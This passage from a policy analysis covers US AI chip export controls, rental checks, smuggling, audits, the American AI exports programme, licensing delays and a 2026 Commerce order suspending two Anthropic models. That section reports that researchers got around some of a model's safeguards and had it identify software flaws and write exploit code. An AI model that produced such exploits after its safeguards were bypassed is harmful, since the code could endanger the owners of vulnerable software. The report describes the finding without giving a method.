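Large cloud companies could comply fairly easily, since they already keep contracts and billing records. A Chinese developer might still rent through a company that hides who it is working for, so the cloud provider has to find out who is actually using the account. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs customer checks just to learn how Chinese companies use rented computing power. Even an annual report of each provider's total rentals to Chinese-owned customers would narrow the range of 670,000 to 9 million more than any outside model can.

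Stricter limits on chip rentals could also make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling during 2025 to tighter controls. In the three months when the United States blocked even the H20, smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China. A limit on rentals is therefore likely to work better with location checks than alone.

### Sending someone to look

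Audits can catch both missing chips and suspicious customers if auditors are allowed into the site. The first count at Megaspeed found only 63% of the chips, and people outside Nvidia still can't check the company's later claim that it found nearly all the rest. An audit would be more convincing if an independent inspector compared serial numbers with import records and sent the results to BIS as well as the seller.

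BIS has far too few people to do this everywhere. As recently as 2025 it had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australia. If each visit took two working days, then visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects once would take

$$117 \times 2 = 234 \text{ working days}$$

or about a year of that officer's time, with nothing left for Thailand, Singapore or Indonesia. Local governments and private auditors could do many of the visits. BIS also needs analysts who can choose the right sites, because an inspector who arrives after the servers have gone learns little.

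*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, but the rules provide no way to do it. Location checks would automatically give a small staff a list of chips that had moved or stopped responding. Inspectors could then focus on the sites where those chips were installed and on customers whose rentals look odd.

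### Whether a government-backed package is safer

The American export programme mainly checks the companies selling a package, often before there is a buyer, but most alleged diversion began with buyers or intermediaries.

Approval can even mislead. Megaspeed and Aperia were both official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which made them look reliable to other companies. Government designation could have the same effect if BIS asked fewer questions about a package's customer because the package was getting a faster licence review.

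A full package has two practical advantages. The companies that run its cloud, security and applications stay in contact with the customer, and would probably notice if a large share of the servers went missing. And if an American cloud company keeps ownership of the chips, the customer can't resell them. An on-demand deal that supplies only accelerators has neither advantage, and is about as risky as an ordinary sale to the same buyer.

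To find out whether packages are safer than ordinary sales, BIS would need the same records for both: how many chips arrived, how many were still at the declared site a year later, and how much of their computing power went to Chinese-owned customers. It should also compare similar buyers, because a ministry is unlikely to smuggle chips however it buys them. A programme that sold mostly to ministries would therefore look safe even if its checks had no effect.

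The comparison will take time. Suppose 5% of ordinary sales lead to diversion and packages are no safer. The chance of seeing no diversion at all in the first 33 package sales would still be

$$0.95^{33} \approx 18\%$$

so a clean record at that point would be weak evidence. After 90 sales the chance would be about 1%, and officials could start to claim that the packages were safer.

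## Whether the American programme adds sales and can be relied on

An export programme succeeds only if it produces sales that would not have happened without it. Economists call this test additionality. If the designated consortia sign $10 billion of contracts and would have signed $8 billion anyway, the programme has added $2 billion. Nobody can observe the $8 billion directly, so officials and critics argue about it using indirect evidence.

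### Deals that companies would have made anyway

Shortly before applications closed in June 2026, Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that most sales credited to the American programme would already have been on their way. They supported its aim of reaching undecided countries before Chinese suppliers do, but objected that Commerce let applicants choose the markets. Companies prefer markets where they already expect to sell, and government help changes least there. The first project marketed under the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally whose companies already buy from American suppliers.

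They also warned that government branding could reduce sales. France put its national health-data platform on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible US access to the data, and eventually switched to a French provider. A ministry in a similar position might find an American package harder to defend at home if American diplomats had promoted it.

Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted Commerce to publish a list of priority markets, mainly large countries that might otherwise settle on Chinese technology. Companies seeking help with a particular deal would have to name the obstacle and explain how the government could remove it. In the few cases where only a government could get a deal started, officials would turn the foreign buyer's needs into a specification and invite American companies to bid. Federal lenders would support whichever eligible bid the buyer chose.

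Commerce could still ask companies to name the obstacle they face when the programme is in its on-demand phase, which would take almost no effort. A company that can't name one probably doesn't need help. Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge a harder problem, which is that deals needing government support are also the most likely to be bad ones. Banks may refuse to finance a data centre because of political risk, or because nobody wants to rent the chips.

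The government responds that companies want the programme. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, told Congress in July that the 78 applications were about three times what officials had expected, and that some came from small and medium-sized businesses. This is weak evidence that the programme adds sales, because a company benefits from free help even with a deal it has nearly closed. The Commerce Department had partly addressed the critics' other complaint by telling applicants that the strongest cases would involve a customer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

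Malaysia is the best example so far of American officials changing a sale. It agreed to add an American system after Marco Rubio called its prime minister. But Rubio called before Commerce had designated any packages, so the change resulted from ordinary diplomacy and an offer of $50 million.

### What the $383 billion counts

The U.S. Department of Commerce's $383 billion total for deals it supported covers 216 contracts across all industries. The department says these contracts contain $322.6 billion of American exports and support 1.3 million jobs. It published the total on 22 October, more than three weeks before it named the first packages, so the total is not evidence of those packages' sales.

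The total includes every contract won with government help, whether or not the help mattered. The average contract is worth about $1.8 billion, so a few very large orders could also explain much of the increase since the Biden administration.

Other official totals are also hard to interpret. At the July hearing, Commerce reported $428 billion of deals for 2025 alone, more than the Advocacy Center's total for 21 months, so its offices evidently count different things. The State Department said it had played a part in deals worth more than $515 billion since January 2025. Adding these figures together could count some deals more than once, because both departments may have helped with the same ones.

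Even if government help caused only 1% of the $383 billion, that would still be $3.8 billion of sales, a good return for a small office. But Commerce has published nothing to show whether the share is 1% or 50%.

### Whether the finance is new

The programme offers consortia faster referral to existing federal lenders but provides no new money. This could still add a sale if the buyer can't borrow on reasonable terms elsewhere. If a ministry borrowed $100 million over ten years and an American guarantee cut its interest rate from 9% to 6%, its yearly payments would fall from about $15.6 million to $13.6 million. The $20 million saved over the life of the loan might decide the purchase.

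But the same ministry could apply for the guarantee without buying a designated package. The programme's own contribution is the time it saves and any deals the lender would not otherwise have heard of. It will probably help least when the consortium includes a company like Amazon or Microsoft, which can finance a data centre itself.

### How long a licence takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS described this as fast, given the 90-day legal benchmark and a 43-day government shutdown. In fiscal 2023 the average was 38 days.

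Senator Elizabeth Warren compared those two averages in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) and asked whether staff losses had caused the delays. But BIS gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so by its own figures most of the slowdown came before Trump returned to office. The 2024 annual report, which Warren was still requesting, might confirm this.

Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 of them in early 2026, and 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Among the seven that did not list China as a primary market, the median was 135 days. CSIS recruited respondents through industry associations and warned that dissatisfied companies may have been more likely to reply. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026)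 reports that some applications for exports to China had been pending for one to two years.

The official average and the complaints could both be accurate, because the average covers only applications that BIS has finished. Suppose it decides 90 out of 100 applications in 40 days each, and has held the other ten for 300 days without a decision. The published average would be 40 days, but the average wait so far would be

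$$\frac{90 \times 40 + 10 \times 300}{100} = 66 \text{ days}$$

None of these figures covers AI chips for partner countries separately, which is what a buyer of an American package most needs to know.

BIS should be able to put the packages first without delaying other applicants much. If each of the 33 generated 20 licence applications a year, that would be 660, or about 2% of the total. But priority may not help if the delay comes from the bureau's leadership. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence. When companies complained, he told them to call him. A person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control had created a backlog.

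If the report is right, large companies already get an informal kind of priority review, and the programme's priority review would mainly help small ones. Chip shortages also reduce the value of priority review, because an exporter that applies for a licence when it orders chips due in six months loses no time to a 62-day review.

### The cost of an empty data centre

Licence delays hurt most when the building is ready and the chips are available. Take a 20-megawatt data centre with room for 10,000 accelerators. Suppose the owner borrowed $200 million at 9% to build it, and pays $500,000 a month for staff, security and reserved power. If the chips arrive four months late, the empty building costs

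$$4 \times \left(\frac{\$200 \text{ million} \times 0.09}{12} + \$0.5 \text{ million}\right) = \$8 \text{ million}$$

At $3 an hour, with 70% of the chips rented out at any time, the accelerators would also have brought in

$$4 \times 10{,}000 \times 730 \times 0.70 \times \$3 \approx \$61 \text{ million}$$

The owner may not lose all of that income, since it can rent out the chips when they arrive. But it loses the income for good if a customer signs with someone else or newer chips lower rental prices in the meantime.

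Each month that priority review saves is therefore worth at least $2 million to this owner. Cutting a review from 62 days to 38 would save about $1.6 million, and cutting it from 135 days to 38 would save about $6.5 million. At $50,000 per installed accelerator, the chips would cost $500 million, so even the larger saving is only 1.3% of the hardware bill. That saving is useful, but it wouldn't persuade many buyers to switch suppliers. A firm delivery date might matter more, because the owner could plan its borrowing and customer contracts around it.

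### Who would do the work

BIS lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, between 2024 and the spring of 2026, according to the Bloomberg report. The unit that writes the rules and handles licences lost almost a fifth of its staff, including the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers. The person familiar with the bureau said many of those who left were disgruntled and had refused to change how they worked.

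Congress increased BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement. BIS can use more investigators, though they won't reduce the licence backlog. According to Mondaq, a later budget request did not mention the backlog. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, and recommended that Commerce start long-term workforce planning. Commerce agreed with the recommendation.

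The Foreign Commercial Service, which runs the programme overseas, is also small. It has about 200 people and works in roughly a third of US diplomatic posts. Fogel said those posts cover about 95% of the world economy. The countries left out are presumably smaller and poorer, and some of them have few American suppliers and would gain most from an introduction.

### Two years of changing rules

A large data centre can easily take two years to plan and build. The table follows a Malaysian data-centre company that started planning in January 2025.

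| Date | Change in the United States | What it meant for the company |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule | A national limit on chip imports was due in May |
| May 2025 | BIS said it would not enforce the rule and warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips | The limit disappeared, and the main alternative became riskier |
| September to November 2025 | BIS extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change for a year | New ownership checks on customers and suppliers, soon put on hold |
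| May 2026 | BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned buyers everywhere need a licence | A licence requirement if the company had a Chinese parent |
| June 2026 | Commerce barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, then lifted the order | No access to those models for almost three weeks |
| November 2026 | BIS required licences for Malaysia and limited rentals to Chinese companies | A licence for new advanced chips, and another for large Chinese contracts |

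Some of these changes helped buyers, and a company in Abu Dhabi would have gained far more from the UAE's exemption in July 2026. But the Malaysian company could not have predicted the sequence, and some of the causes had nothing to do with Malaysia. For example, BIS suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade truce between Washington and Beijing. Designation doesn't protect a buyer from such changes.

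There is some evidence that American licensing has made exporters lose business. In the CSIS survey, 54% of respondents said delays had lost them business or contracts, and 62% said delays had damaged relationships with existing customers, some of whom were looking for suppliers outside the American licensing system. However, most respondents sold to China, and the questions were about slow licences rather than changing rules.

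The November rule affected orders more directly. Within days, Nvidia stopped server makers from shipping to four of the five listed countries. According to Just Security, unpredictable export controls have encouraged India's government to hedge against relying on American technology. Public examples of a foreign buyer cancelling an American order because the rules kept changing are hard to find. Most large buyers still want Nvidia's chips enough to put up with the uncertainty, so for now it has led buyers to look for second suppliers more than it has reduced sales.

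### The order that shut down two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

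The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker models could do the same. But Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior administration official attributed the controls to the company's response to the problem. The government did not publish its letter or evidence at the time, so outsiders had difficulty judging the danger.

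On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to bring the model into "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models for testing.

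The order is no longer in force, but lifting it didn't settle whether Commerce had the power to issue it. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item. The department had also said in published opinions that using software over a network was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. When BIS restricted chip rentals in November, it avoided this problem by controlling the chips instead.

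A hosted model proved easier to withdraw from a foreign government than a chip. Accelerators in a ministry's own data centre would have kept working that weekend, but any service built on Fable 5 would have needed another model at once. Good relations with Washington would not have helped the ministry, since the order covered all foreigners. American users also lost access, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. A company with better nationality checks might have cut off only its foreign customers.

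The interruption was short, and there is little public evidence of lasting commercial damage. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't prove that customers left.

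### Figures that would show whether it works

Commerce could publish each contract that a designated package wins, with its value, the layers sold, the help provided and whether the buyer had a Chinese offer. The 45 applications that were not on the first list also provide a useful comparison group. If designated consortia win no more business than similar applicants in the same countries, the programme is probably adding few sales. The comparison would be imperfect because Commerce presumably chose the stronger proposals first.

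The Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation could report how much they lend for these packages and how often a commercial lender had already turned the buyer down. Loans that replace ordinary bank credit add much less to sales than loans no other lender would make.

BIS should report how long licences take. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require it to give average and median processing times for each destination country and type of item. To show whether priority review is faster, BIS would also need to report times for designated packages separately from those for other exports, and include applications still waiting for a decision. Buyers would see a real benefit if, for example, packages for Malaysia got an answer in 40 days while comparable exports took 130, but they could ignore the promise of priority review if both took 130.
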